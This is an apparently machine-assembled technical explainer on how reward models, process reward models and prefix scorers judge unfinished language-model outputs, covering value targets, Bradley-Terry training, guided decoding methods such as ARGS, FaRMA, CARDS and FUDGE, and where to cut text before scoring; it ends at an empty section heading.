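# How far to trust judgments of unfinished AI outputs, by reward models and by people

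## What it means to score an unfinished answer

A large language model writes an answer in order, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Automated systems and people both judge many answers before they are finished. Some systems score several partial answers and continue only the most promising. Others stop weak candidates early to save computing time. People who watch an answer appear on a screen, or who rate an excerpt, often form an opinion long before the end. All these judgments concern text that the judge has not seen, so their worth depends on how well the visible part predicts the rest and on what the early score was supposed to measure.

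Several of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and collecting rewards. The *prefix* is everything in an output up to the point of judgment, and the *completion* is the text that follows and finishes the output. The *policy* is the language model writing the output, treated as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token. A *reward model* gives a response a score, and developers usually train it on pairs of responses labeled with which one people preferred. In the standard setup, described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the reward model gives one score to the entire response. For mathematics and code, a direct check often replaces the reward model, and the score is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

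An unfinished answer can be scored on its quality so far, based on whether the steps are correct, the writing is clear, and it has begun to answer the question. The score can also be a forecast of how good the finished answer will be. These two scores can differ a lot. If a solution has an error in its second line, but one of a kind the model nearly always corrects later, its quality so far is poor even though the final answer will probably be good. The reverse happens when the model flawlessly restates a problem that is far too hard for it to solve.

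Process reward models (PRMs) score each step of a piece of reasoning, and their scores can be read in both ways. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a PRM as a reward function on partial trajectories and relates it to functions that forecast future reward. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) list correctness, progress towards a solution and fit with human preferences as what PRMs usually learn to measure. They then propose reading the normalised score as the probability that the answer will end well. Read that way, the scores from even the best PRMs they tested were often too high.

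### The value of a prefix

The forecasting reading has an exact form. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, give no reward to any token until the model emits its end-of-text marker, at which point the whole score arrives. The *value* of a prefix is then the average final score when a stated policy writes the rest:

V(prefix) = E[ r(prefix + completion) ]

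Here r is the score of the finished response, and E is the average over all completions the policy might write, weighted by probability. If the outcome can only be right or wrong, the value is the probability that the finished response is right.

*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the possible outputs as a tree, with the prompt at the root, prefixes at the branching points and finished answers at the leaves. The value of a prefix is the average score of the leaves beyond it. There are too many leaves to score them all, so researchers estimate the value from *rollouts*, which are completions sampled from the prefix. If twelve of sixteen rollouts reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.11. Rollouts are slow, so developers also train *prefix scorers*, models that estimate the value directly from the text.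 A prefix scorer trained alongside a policy during reinforcement learning is called a *critic*.

The value of a prefix depends on the stated policy, which includes both the model that finishes it and the rules of generation. Suppose one prefix sets up an elegant proof that needs a difficult lemma, and another sets up a long but routine calculation. A strong model might finish the proof correctly 95 times in 100 and the calculation 80 times, while a weak model might finish the proof correctly 20 times and the calculation 60 times. The first prefix is then better for the strong model, and the second is better for the weak one. Hariri and colleagues treat a cap on length as one of the ways an output can end, and they count an output as invalid if it hits the cap before giving a usable answer. A tighter cap therefore lowers the value of a rambling prefix.

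A PRM normally has no access to any of this. As Park and colleagues point out, the chance of success depends on the finishing model and the inference method, and neither is among the PRM's inputs. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the resulting error into two parts:

score − V₂ = (score − V₁) + (V₁ − V₂)

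V₁ is the value under the policy that produced the training rollouts, and V₂ is the value under the policy that will actually finish the text. The first bracket is the scorer's own error. The second is the difference in value between the two policies, which remains even if the scorer estimates V₁ perfectly. For example, if a strong model completes a prefix correctly 90% of the time and a weak model 30%, a scorer that learned from the strong model and returns 0.85 is off by 0.05 for the strong model and by 0.55 for the weak one.

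Qiao and colleagues looked for this effect with a scorer for problems that combine text and images. They had a weak two-billion-parameter model finish each partial answer sixteen times and compared its success rate with the score. The scores were too high on both UniGeo, a problem set represented in the training data, and MathVision, which was new to the scorer, and more so on MathVision. On UniGeo, the likely cause is that the weak model finished the answers instead of the original policy, because the scorer's errors on another familiar set centred on zero when the original policy finished them. On MathVision, the change of model and the unfamiliar problems probably both contributed, and the comparison does not separate their effects.

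### Mean, soft and best-case targets

The average is only one way to summarize the scores of possible endings as a single number. Suppose prefix A always ends with a score of 1, while prefix B ends with a score of 0 or 1.8 with equal chance.

| Target | Prefix A | Prefix B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean final score | 1 | 0.9 |
| Soft value, β = 0.5 | 1 | 1.47 |
| Best case | 1 | 1.8 |

On the mean, A is ahead. On the best case, B is. The soft value lies between the two:

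soft V(prefix) = β · log E[ exp(r / β) ]

The exponential gives high scores extra weight, and the positive number β sets how much. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the formula approaches the mean as β grows and the maximum as β shrinks to zero. In the example, the ranking of A and B reverses at a β of about 4.

The soft value equals the highest average score any policy could reach from the prefix, after a penalty for departing from the original policy, a fact that Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) use in *Q♯*. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For prefix B at β = 0.5, the best such policy reaches the good ending about 97% of the time. Its average score is 1.75, and subtracting the penalty of 0.29 leaves roughly 1.47. The soft value therefore assumes that the policy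 finishing the text will be steered towards high reward, within the limits set by the penalty.

Zhou and colleagues give a starker case, in which one branch always yields 0.1 and the other yields 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. The means are 0.1 and 0.05, but at β = 0.1 the soft values are 0.1 and about 0.70. They prove that as the penalty vanishes, decoding guided by the mean, as in Mudgal and colleagues' method, settles on the guaranteed 0.1, while decoding guided by the soft value finds the path to 1. On MATH, a set of competition problems, soft guidance raised the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model from 43.9% to 46.7%, against 45.3% for the mean-based method. That gap is modest, but soft guidance changed the original model far less, with a KL divergence of 8.7 against 26.8. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024)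 uses the same idea under the name "twist functions", which carry information about future rewards back to the prefix.

When outcomes are only right or wrong, scoring an unfinished answer by its best possible completion does little to separate good prefixes from bad ones. The score is 1 for every *viable prefix*, one that can still lead to a correct final answer, and 0 for the rest. Almost any prefix is viable in principle, since the model could write that it has made a mistake and start over. The best-case score is more useful for ruling out prefixes that cannot succeed. Hariri and colleagues describe a partial check as sound for rejection only if failing it guarantees that every completion fails. For example, if the task is to write a paragraph without the letter e and an e has already appeared, the model can stop without losing a correct answer. Learned scorers generally don't provide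 this guarantee.

The right target depends on what happens after the judgment. Hariri and colleagues show that the mean is the best possible score when the system commits to one prefix and returns one completion of it. If the system instead collects several finished answers and chooses among them, a prefix's value depends on the other answers in the collection. With two completions of B and a reliable way to keep the better one, the expected result is 1.35, and B now beats A. Two early scores may therefore disagree without either being wrong, if they were estimates of different targets.

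### How one token changes the forecast

For right-or-wrong outcomes there is an exact rule for how the value should move as text arrives. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, derive it from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let V be the probability of success before the next token. Let p₁ be the probability of that token, at that point, among runs that go on to succeed, and p₀ its probability among runs that go on to fail. Of all runs through this prefix, a share V·p₁ produce the token and succeed, and a share (1 − V)·p₀ produce it and fail. The new value is the successful share of the runs that contain the token:

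V′ = V·p₁ / (V·p₁ + (1 − V)·p₀)

Dividing V′ by 1 − V′ removes the denominator and leaves a simpler relation between the odds:

V′ / (1 − V′) = [ V / (1 − V) ] · (p₁ / p₀)

Each token adds log(p₁/p₀) to the log-odds of success. This holds if the policy is fixed, later rewards are not discounted, the value is strictly between 0 and 1, and p₁ and p₀ are positive.

If a prefix has a value of 0.6, the odds of success are 1.5. If the next token is half as likely in successful runs as in failed ones, the odds fall to 0.75 and the value to about 0.43. A token that is equally common in both groups leaves the value unchanged, however impressive it sounds. An opening such as "Great question" should change the value only to the extent that answers beginning that way end better or worse than others from the same starting point.

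*Characterizing Tradeoffs in Language Model Decoding with Informational Interpretations* (Chang, Cohen and Sung, 2023) had earlier expressed a token's worth as the log of the ratio of the chance of success after the token to the chance before it. That measure compares successful runs with all runs, while Wang and colleagues' measure compares them with failed runs, but the two have the same sign for any given token.

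The actual chance that an unfinished answer will turn out correct can change abruptly. Wang and colleagues estimated this chance by rollout at several points in mathematical solutions. In one, the estimate fell by 0.992 when the text moved from a correct step, sin² x = 0, to the false claim that x = 0 is the only solution. Their critic predicted a slight rise there. In a different solution, a correct counting step raised the estimate by 0.430.

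### Why a good forecast has no predictable drift

A single token can raise or lower the value, but the average change is zero. If, in the same example, a token has probability 0.2 in successful runs and 0.4 in failed ones, it appears in 28% of all runs (0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.4) and lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.43. In the other 72%, a different token appears and the value averages 0.67. The weighted average, 0.28 × 0.43 + 0.72 × 0.67, is again 0.6. Mudgal and colleagues state the general result that the expected change in value is exactly zero when the base policy picks the next token. Because this holds at every token, the value of a prefix equals the average final score of its continuations.

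*Early-score bias* is a systematic gap between the early scores of prefixes with some feature and the final quality they lead to. To test for it, an evaluator can collect prefixes that share a feature, such as a confident first sentence, have the stated policy finish them, and compare the average early score with the average final score. If the final average is lower, the early scores overrated those prefixes.

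Scores should show no drift within any group that a reader could identify from the prefix alone. Overall calibration, where 70% of the prefixes scored 0.7 succeed, is not enough because errors in different groups can cancel. For example, among prefixes scored 0.7, those with confident openings might succeed 60% of the time and those with plain openings 80%. Groups defined by how the answer ended can't be used to test the scorer, since their scores will drift under any forecast.

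The simple form of the test is for estimates of the mean, and other types of score can behave differently. A soft value should fall on average as the text proceeds. For prefix B, it starts at 1.47 and ends at 0.9 on average, with no mistake anywhere. A best-case score can only fall or stay the same. Log-odds can drift even when the underlying probabilities do not.

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turned the no-drift property into a regression. (A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present one.) They had a judge model rate, from 0 to 1, the belief a language model expressed at the start of its reasoning and again at the end, and then fitted

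change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × initial belief + error

A rational reasoner should have a slope β₁ of zero. Tests on event forecasts, value-laden debates and predictions of whether a conference would accept a paper showed widespread violations. Most were cases of "belief entrenchment", in which a model that began by leaning one way ended up leaning further that way. Noise in the initial rating lowers the slope, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the positive slopes.

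The method's slope doesn't detect a uniform error. A scorer that overrates every prefix by 0.2 has a slope of zero, and its bias appears only in β₀. Testing for bias from a particular feature also requires including that feature in the regression as a predictor. A more serious problem is that the final score may be unreliable. On questions with known outcomes, He and colleagues found that stronger entrenchment went with lower accuracy. A predictable gap between early and late judgments shows that at least one is flawed, and in the entrenched cases the late one is suspect. The gap is evidence that the early score was too high only if the final score can be trusted.

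A language model's successive forecasts may also drift. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the same condition to a model's predictions as the model conditions on text it has just generated, and describes earlier synthetic experiments in which modern models violated that condition.

### Scores on different scales

All of this assumes that the early and final scores are on the same scale, which they often are not. A reward model trained on whole responses may give every fragment a low score because it lacks an ending. In that case, all scores rise as the text grows, even for a prefix that was overrated. Discounting, a common reinforcement learning technique that shrinks rewards more the further off they are, has a similar effect, because a prefix's score starts low and rises simply as the end gets closer. According to the textbook cited above, training on human feedback usually doesn't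 use discounting.

Comparing ranks instead of raw scores avoids part of the problem. One can rank prefixes of the same length written for the same prompt, rank the finished answers, and check whether those with a given feature drop in rank. One can also fit a line that predicts final scores from early ones across all prefixes, then look at the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted final scores. If an early score of 2 usually leads to a final score of 2.6, but answers with confident openings that score 2 end at 2.2, they finish 0.4 below the prediction even though their raw scores rose.

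Park and colleagues note that best-of-N, which generates N complete answers and returns the one with the highest score, depends only on how the scores rank the answers. Deciding how many answers to generate, however, requires accurate probabilities. By Park and colleagues' formula, a 95% chance of at least one correct answer takes 5 samples if each has a 50% chance of being correct, and 29 if each has a 10% chance. A scorer that returns 0.5 when the true probability is 0.1 may rank unfinished answers perfectly and still lead the system to stop after 5 samples when it needs 29.

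How far to trust an early score depends on three measurements. Agreement with the final score is how closely the early score matches the one the same scorer or reader gives the finished answer. Agreement with true final quality is how closely the early score matches a check outside the scorer, such as a verified solution, a program's tests or a careful reading of the whole answer. Early-score bias is the gap in these comparisons for unfinished answers with a particular feature.

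An early score can do well on one of these and badly on another. If a reward model gives extra credit for an assured tone, in both the opening lines and the full text, its early and final scores will agree closely and show no drift, but both will be wrong in the same direction. An early score can also correlate well with quality and still be biased if the feature that triggers the bias is rare. If 2 prefixes in 100 get far too high a score, the correlation may barely fall, but a system that keeps only the top-scoring prefix will very likely keep one of those two.

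## Reward models built for whole answers, applied to fragments

Most reward models are trained only on finished answers. Several decoding methods use them to score fragments because developers who already have such a model can use it without further training. How informative the scores are depends partly on how the model was trained and partly on where the fragment stops.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

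The training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It turns the scores of two answers to the same prompt into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the choice people actually made:

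loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(rejected) )

If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss is 0.13 if the preferred answer leads by 2 and 2.13 if it trails by 2. Training therefore pushes the preferred answer's score above the other's.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged. A score of zero therefore has no particular meaning. Both answers are complete, so the formula includes no scores for prefixes.

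### Using the model at every token

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, nevertheless used such a model to steer text one token at a time. The name stands for "Alignment as Reward-Guided Search". At each step, the language model proposes its k most likely next tokens. The method appends each candidate to the text so far, has the reward model score the result, and computes

score(token) = LM(token) + w · r(text so far + token)

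where LM(token) is the language model's own score for the token and w sets the weight of the reward. The greedy version keeps the token with the highest total and repeats the process. With ten candidates, an answer of 128 tokens takes 1,280 reward scores, and all but the last few concern text that stops in the middle of something.

Khanov and colleagues tested this on HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their reward model picked the preferred finished answer in 74.58% of validation pairs. Guidance raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding, but they measured that reward with the same model that guided the answers. GPT-4, as an outside judge, rated the guided answers at least as good as the greedy ones in 64.33% of cases, and at least as good as those from top-k sampling, which draws at random from the most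 likely tokens, in 54.33%. Both figures count ties in favour of guidance, so the second is compatible with no advantage over top-k sampling.

As the weight w on prefix scores increased, the average reward of the finished answers rose, then fell. If prefix scores were good forecasts, giving them more weight should not have made the final scores worse. Khanov and colleagues suspected that a large weight favours "short-term rewards" at the expense of the whole answer. The method is still a common point of comparison. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), for example, runs it with 25 candidates and a weight of 0.5 or 1.

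### Why the training leaves prefix scores open

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on full answers may give any score to a partial one. They write the score of a text as a sum of contributions from its tokens. The preference data constrain the total for a finished answer but not how the total builds up. For a three-token answer with a score of 3, the running score could be (1, 2, 3), (0, 0, 3) or (10, 6, 3), and the training loss would be the same.

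In the second of these patterns, every prefix scores zero and the whole reward comes with the last token. During guided decoding, the reward term is therefore equal for all candidates until the end, so the language model generates text as if it had no guidance, even though its reward model ranks finished answers perfectly.

A small example shows how far two equally good reward models can diverge. A user asks a language model whether 91 is prime. The model can open its answer in two ways, and each opening has two possible endings.

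| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll test small divisors." | 1 | 0 |
| "It looks prime." | 0 | 5 |
| "I'll test small divisors. 7 × 13 = 91, so no." | 3 | 3 |
| "I'll test small divisors. None works, so yes." | −1 | −1 |
| "It looks prime. But 7 × 13 = 91, so no." | 2 | 2 |
| "It looks prime. So yes." | −2 | −2 |

The two models agree on all four finished answers, so they have the same loss on every possible comparison of those answers, and collecting more comparisons could never distinguish them. Suppose the language model gives the first opening a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4, and each opening counts as one step with w = 1. Adding the log-probabilities to the rewards gives totals of 0.49 and −0.92 under Model 1, which selects the first opening, and −0.51 and 4.08 under Model 2, which selects the second. If the language model is equally likely to choose either ending,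 the true values of the openings are 1 and 0. Model 1's rewards happen to match these values, while Model 2 ranks the openings in the wrong order.

### What a real network does with a fragment

The theorem covers only what the loss permits, and real reward models are much more constrained. The same network, with the same weights, scores both fragments and finished answers, so raising the score of "It looks prime." to 5 would probably also change the scores of finished answers that begin that way. Finished answers also vary in length, and a fragment that stops at the end of a sentence may look just like a short finished answer. The network therefore applies what it learned from finished answers to fragments. This makes its scores for fragments somewhat informative, but training never corrects those scores when they are wrong.

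The experiments fit this middle position. On summaries of Reddit posts, Rashid and colleagues measured an average reward of 1.57 for ARGS and −0.11 for top-k sampling. Some of that gap may come from greedy selection, which top-k sampling lacks. In English-to-German translation, where decoding was greedy both with and without ARGS, adding ARGS lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 31.7 to 29.4. The standard errors were above 3, so the drop could be due to chance.

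They also checked fragments against human judgment. They took 40 pairs of summaries, cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people chose the summary in each pair that looked more promising to complete. The reward model agreed with them 50%, 43% and 50% of the time on the fragments, from shortest to longest, and 80% of the time on whole summaries. It seems to do no better than chance on fragments. But there were only ten pairs at each length, even before ties were removed, and the two people were guessing how the fragments would end. The result is a reason to be suspicious of the scores for fragments, but it is too little evidence to measure how bad they are.

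### Training on prefixes that inherit a label

The repair that Rashid and colleagues proposed is to put prefixes into the loss. They cut both answers of a pair to the same number of tokens and assume that the preferred answer's prefix is also the preferred prefix:

loss at length i = −log σ( r(first i tokens of preferred) − r(first i tokens of rejected) )

Each prefix gets the label of its full answer, which may be wrong for the prefix in a single pair. If two solutions are equally good until the rejected one makes an error in its last line, every earlier prefix of that solution is still labeled as rejected. The hope is that such cases average out across many pairs, because good beginnings should also appear in preferred answers.

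Rashid and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, applying σ to the difference between two prefix scores gives the probability that an answer continuing the first prefix beats one continuing the second. This forecast is about completions by whoever or whatever wrote the answers in the preference dataset, not by the language model that will finish the text. Real datasets also contain most long prefixes only once, so the network has to average across prefixes it treats as similar.

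The repaired model, PARGS, clearly helped with summaries. Its greedy version reached an average reward of 2.06, against 1.57 for ARGS, and its sampling version reached 2.36. On HH-RLHF dialogue, the score rose only from −0.97 to −0.88, well within the noise. Generating ten complete answers and keeping the best scored 0.17 there, far above either method, but required generating more text.

The repair also does not reproduce the policy that reinforcement learning on finished answers would give. Computing that policy's exact next-token probabilities would require summing over every possible completion. Rashid and colleagues showed that their method instead samples in proportion to a ratio of two policies, one optimised for prefixes of the current length and the other for prefixes one token shorter. They accept this difference to avoid the sum.

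An inherited label is least reliable for short prefixes, since the two answers may have barely diverged. *From Outcomes to Processes* (2025) therefore gives short prefixes less weight in training when the model is uncertain which is better. It also keeps the new model close to an existing reward model for full answers, which matches human preferences more often. Another approach drops inherited labels and trains a model to predict the final score directly.

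### Should a prefix get credit for its best ending?

In a follow-up paper, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025) argued against the inherited labels used in their earlier method. Their counterexample has just three comparisons, in which the best answer beats the second-best and the second-best beats each of two poor answers. The best answer and the two poor ones open the same way, while the second-best opens differently.

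The shared opening has won once and lost twice, so the method learns a one-in-three chance of winning for it and scores it 0.69 below the other opening. Guided decoding then tends to choose the other opening, which cannot lead to the best answer. The score reflects how often each opening appears with good and bad endings in the dataset, and those frequencies may be an accident of data collection.

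The paper makes the same objection to the method of Mudgal and colleagues, which scores a prefix by its average outcome. Suppose one prefix leads to a score of 6 or −6 with equal chance, and another always leads to 4. The averages are 0 and 4, so the method prefers the second prefix, even though only the first can lead to a 6.

That is the right choice if the language model finishes the text unaided. But in guided decoding the scorer can also act at the next step, where it could steer away from −6 and towards 6, so an average over unguided completions undervalues the first opening. The objection is therefore strong against using these scores for continued steering, but weak against using them to pick a prefix that will be finished without the scorer.

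The proposed remedy, called FaRMA, scores a prefix by its best extension. It requires that

V(prefix) = max over next tokens of V(prefix + token)

If the score of a prefix equals the highest score among its one-token extensions at every step through the end of the answer, it also equals the score of the best finished answer that begins with that prefix. Training alternates between the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on full answers and a squared penalty for breaking this rule on prefixes. To reduce the compute needed to find the highest score, the network scores every possible next token in one pass. Rashid and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, no prefix can score higher than one that leads to the best answer.

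This is the best-case target described earlier, which hardly separates one opening from another. It also doesn't reflect how unlikely the good ending is. If the path to 6 had a probability of one in a thousand, the prefix would still score 6, although the necessary token might never be among the decoder's candidates. A soft value, which takes that probability into account, seems a better match for guided decoding. Taking a maximum also tends to select overestimates. If ten tokens all have a true score of 1 and the network's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.5, the highest of the ten estimates will average about 1.77.

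On summaries, FaRMA reached an average reward of 2.05, compared with 1.56 for PARGS and 1.46 for ARGS. It needed about 107 model calls per answer, while PARGS needed 642. On dialogue it scored 1.80 against 1.63, with standard errors of nearly 0.2. FaRMA changed the network design as well as the target, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from scoring the best ending.

### Where to cut the text

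All these methods must choose where to end a fragment, and the break itself may affect a reward model's score. Suppose an answer has reached "The capital is Canb" and the language model gives the token that completes the word a probability of 0.99. The value at this point is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by their probabilities, so the completing token has 99% of the weight. If the outcome is scored as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, completing the word can change the value by at most 0.01. A large jump in the reward model's score there is therefore an error, which an evaluator can find without sampling any completions.

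Mañas, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* to avoid this problem. They guided image-captioning models with a reward model that penalises mentions of objects not in the picture. They warn that an incomplete word can give an accurate partial caption a lower score than a less accurate one, so they sample whole sentences and score the caption only at full stops. Choosing among 5 candidates for each sentence produced fewer invented objects than choosing among 30 complete captions. The experiments varied the number of sentences between checks but never cut captions mid-word, so they don't show how much an incomplete word lowers the score.

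ARGS is particularly vulnerable if its reward model gives unfinished text lower scores. One candidate token may end the sentence while another opens a new clause, and the reward model would then favour the full stop for reasons unrelated to what the answer says.

*Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the language model's uncertainty about the next token to divide an answer into segments. The method, CARDS, computes the entropy of the next-token probabilities, −Σ p · log p, which is low when one token is nearly certain and high when many are plausible. Entropy tends to be low in the middle of a phrase or idea and high at the start of a new one, so CARDS ends a segment just before a token whose entropy reaches a threshold. The threshold was 3.0 for one of the models tested, which, in natural logarithms, is the entropy of a choice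 among about twenty equally likely tokens. An ordinary reward model then scores the whole text so far, and CARDS either keeps the new segment or samples another.

Li and colleagues checked how often the reward model still preferred the right answer when given only the first few segments of each answer. On HH-RLHF, cutting answers at uncertain points gave the highest accuracy of the schemes they compared, close to that on full answers. A second reward model gave a similar result on another dataset. Scores at these points also tracked the final score more closely than scores at fixed lengths did.

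The argument about near-certain tokens helps explain why. An answer's chances of turning out well can change mostly at points where several continuations are plausible. A segment that runs from one such point to the next contains a choice and the words that follow from it almost automatically. Cutting the segment in the middle gives the reward model the same choice in a form that is harder to read.

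The entropy rule isn't essential, however. When Li and colleagues cut at full stops instead, the average reward rose from 12.17 to 13.44 and GPT-4's rating from 7.66 to 7.80, but each answer took 880 language-model calls rather than 568. Complete sentences seem at least as good for the reward model, and the entropy rule mainly saves computation by producing shorter segments.

In another test, they generated several answers in parallel, averaged the uncertainty across the batch and cut all the answers at the same moment, which put the cuts in less suitable places. The average reward fell from 12.17 for single answers to 10.78 for batches of two and 9.74 for batches of four, probably because of the misplaced cuts. GPT-4's ratings fell less, from 7.66 to 7.41 and 7.48, which suggests that the reward model's own scores exaggerate the damage.

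Li and colleagues go further and propose that, at their cutting points, the reward model's score approximates the value of the prefix under the base model. They argue that this is natural because developers usually fine-tune reward models from the base model. But in their data, longer prefixes scored higher on average, enough that CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the text grows. A true mean value would not drift with length, so this is evidence against reading the scores literally as values. The scores may still rank prefixes of similar length well, which is all that choosing between candidates requires.

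Scores can be distorted further when the reward model and the language model use different tokenizers, the components that split text into tokens. When the language model adds one token, the last few tokens may change in the reward model's version of the text. Li and colleagues found that ARGS produced worse answers when the tokenizers differed. They suspect these changes are the cause but have not confirmed it.

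*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) reports that blocks with a fixed number of tokens suffice when a process reward model does the scoring. Its scorer for harmlessness was actually a general model trained on human preferences, so the claim bears on ordinary reward models too. With that scorer, the search beat best-of-30 on HH-RLHF for all eight language models tested. Fixed blocks make all candidates the same length, so none scores higher just for being longer. Endings cut off mid-sentence also matter less when blocks are long and the candidates differ a lot in content. But the experiments compared ways of distributing samples over blocks, not fixed blocks with sentence-based ones, so they don't show whether better cuts would have helped.

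With an ordinary reward model, the safest place to cut an output is at the end of a sentence or reasoning step. If that takes too much compute, cutting at points of high uncertainty is a reasonable substitute. A system that must generate fixed blocks can trim each candidate back to its last complete sentence before scoring it. Because the trimmed candidates will differ in length and longer ones will tend to score higher, the system should compare each score with the average for prefixes of that length.

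## Scorers trained to forecast how an answer will end

Prefix scorers avoid part of this problem because developers train them on unfinished answers. Each training example pairs the beginning of an answer with a number for how the whole answer turned out. The main training methods differ in what that number is, who wrote the answers and how much weight the early positions get.

### Four training recipes

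Yang and Klein (2021), in *FUDGE*, took finished texts, checked each for a desired attribute such as formality, and gave every prefix of a text the same label: 1 if the finished text had the attribute and 0 if it did not. A text of 300 tokens therefore yields 300 training examples. The scorer returns a probability p for each prefix, and the usual loss for a yes-or-no label y is cross-entropy:

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

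In one of Yang and Klein's tests, GPT-2 was given the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and had to write a second line that kept the meter, rhymed with the first and ended a sentence. They trained a separate scorer for each requirement on ten million passages written by GPT-2, almost none of which contained a correct couplet. The scorers raised the success rate from 0 to 44%, compared with 21% for a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the task. In one case the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. After seven syllables the model wrote "pretty" and then "clear", which put the rhyme in the right place. Scoring only the text so far would not have steered the model toward "pretty".

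In *Controlled Decoding*, Mudgal and colleagues extended the recipe to numerical rewards. The target for every prefix is the reward r of the finished answer, and the loss is the squared error:

loss = ½ · Σ ( V(prefix) − r )², summed over all prefixes of the answer

Their other version, CD-Q, takes its targets from the scorer's own estimates one token later, a technique known as bootstrapping. Until the answer ends, the target is

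target = Σ P(token) · V(prefix + token), summed over all possible next tokens

where P is the base model's probability for the token. At the end, the target is r. These targets are less noisy because they average over every possible next token, and the answers in the dataset can come from any source. However, information about the reward reaches the opening only through all the later estimates, and so do their errors.

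Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, also compute a squared error at every position, but they multiply the error at position t by t and divide the sum by the total of these weights. In a 100-token text, the last ten positions get 19% of the weight and the first ten about 1%. This makes sense if guesses from a few words are mostly noise, but it gives the opening the least influence on training. The division also gives a prefix that continues to 50 tokens about four times as much weight as the same prefix continued to 100, so the learned average leans towards the outcomes of short texts.

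Deng and Raffel trained one of their scorers on two million human-written comments rated for toxicity. Its scores therefore forecast how a human commenter would finish the text, although the method uses them to steer a language model.

Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, kept the Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of finished answers but restricted the form of the reward. Their scorer is itself a language model, and the reward of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the tokens:

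r(answer) = Σ log P_r(token | text before it)

As the previous section explained, preferences between finished answers don't determine how an ordinary reward model scores prefixes. But in this kind of model, the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to 1 at every step, so only one set of token scores fits any given scores for all finished answers. Xu and colleagues proved that every reward function has an equivalent in this form that gives the same preferences between whole answers, so the restriction doesn't limit which of those preferences the model can represent.

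### From a score to the next token

Suppose a user asks whether the sum of two primes is always even. The base model begins with "Yes" with probability 0.8 and "No" with probability 0.2. The scorer estimates that the finished answer will be right 90% of the time after "No" and 30% of the time after "Yes", since the model sometimes gives the counterexample 2 + 3 = 5 and corrects itself.

FUDGE multiplies each token's probability by the forecast chance that the answer will turn out right if that token comes next, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Before rescaling, a token with probability 0.8 and forecast 0.3 gets 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and one with probability 0.2 and forecast 0.9 gets 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the forecasts were exact, doing this at every token would produce the base model's distribution restricted to correct answers. In practice, Yang and Klein score only the 200 most likely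 tokens.

Controlled Decoding and Reward-Augmented Decoding use an exponential instead:

new probability ∝ old probability · exp( λ · V )

The number λ sets how strongly the score steers the text.

| Rule | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Base model alone | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| FUDGE | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| Exponential, λ = 1 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Exponential, λ = 5 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

If the scorer overrated both tokens by 0.1, FUDGE's probability for "Yes" would rise to 0.62, while the exponential rule would give the same result as before. The exponential rule depends only on the difference between the candidates' scores, so a scorer can be wrong about the overall chance of success and still steer well, as long as it is right about which candidate is better.

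How much computation a scorer adds depends mostly on its size. Deng and Raffel's scorer reads left to right and reuses its earlier computations, so it adds only about 3% to the computation needed to run a 65-billion-parameter model. Mudgal and colleagues also used their scorer to choose the best of several sampled blocks of text. This matched the reward of best-of-N with up to ten times fewer samples.

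GenARM multiplies the base model's probability by the scorer's probability raised to a power, which sets how strongly the scorer guides the output. This takes little compute, and a scorer with 7 billion parameters can guide a model with 70 billion. But like FaRMA, GenARM doesn't account for how unlikely the base model is to write the good ending, so it can overrate an opening. Suppose only three answers are possible. X and Y share an opening, and Z has a different one. People prefer X to either of the others eight times in nine and are evenly split between Y and Z. A perfectly trained scorer would give X a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, so the shared opening would get 0.9 even if the base model would almost always continue it to Y.

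Now suppose the base model is equally likely to choose either opening, but writes X only 1% of the time after the shared one. At a strength of 1, the rule picks the shared opening 90% of the time and then ends with Y more than 90% of the time. The rule approximates applying the same rewards to whole answers, which would pick that opening only 52% of the time.

### One label for every prefix

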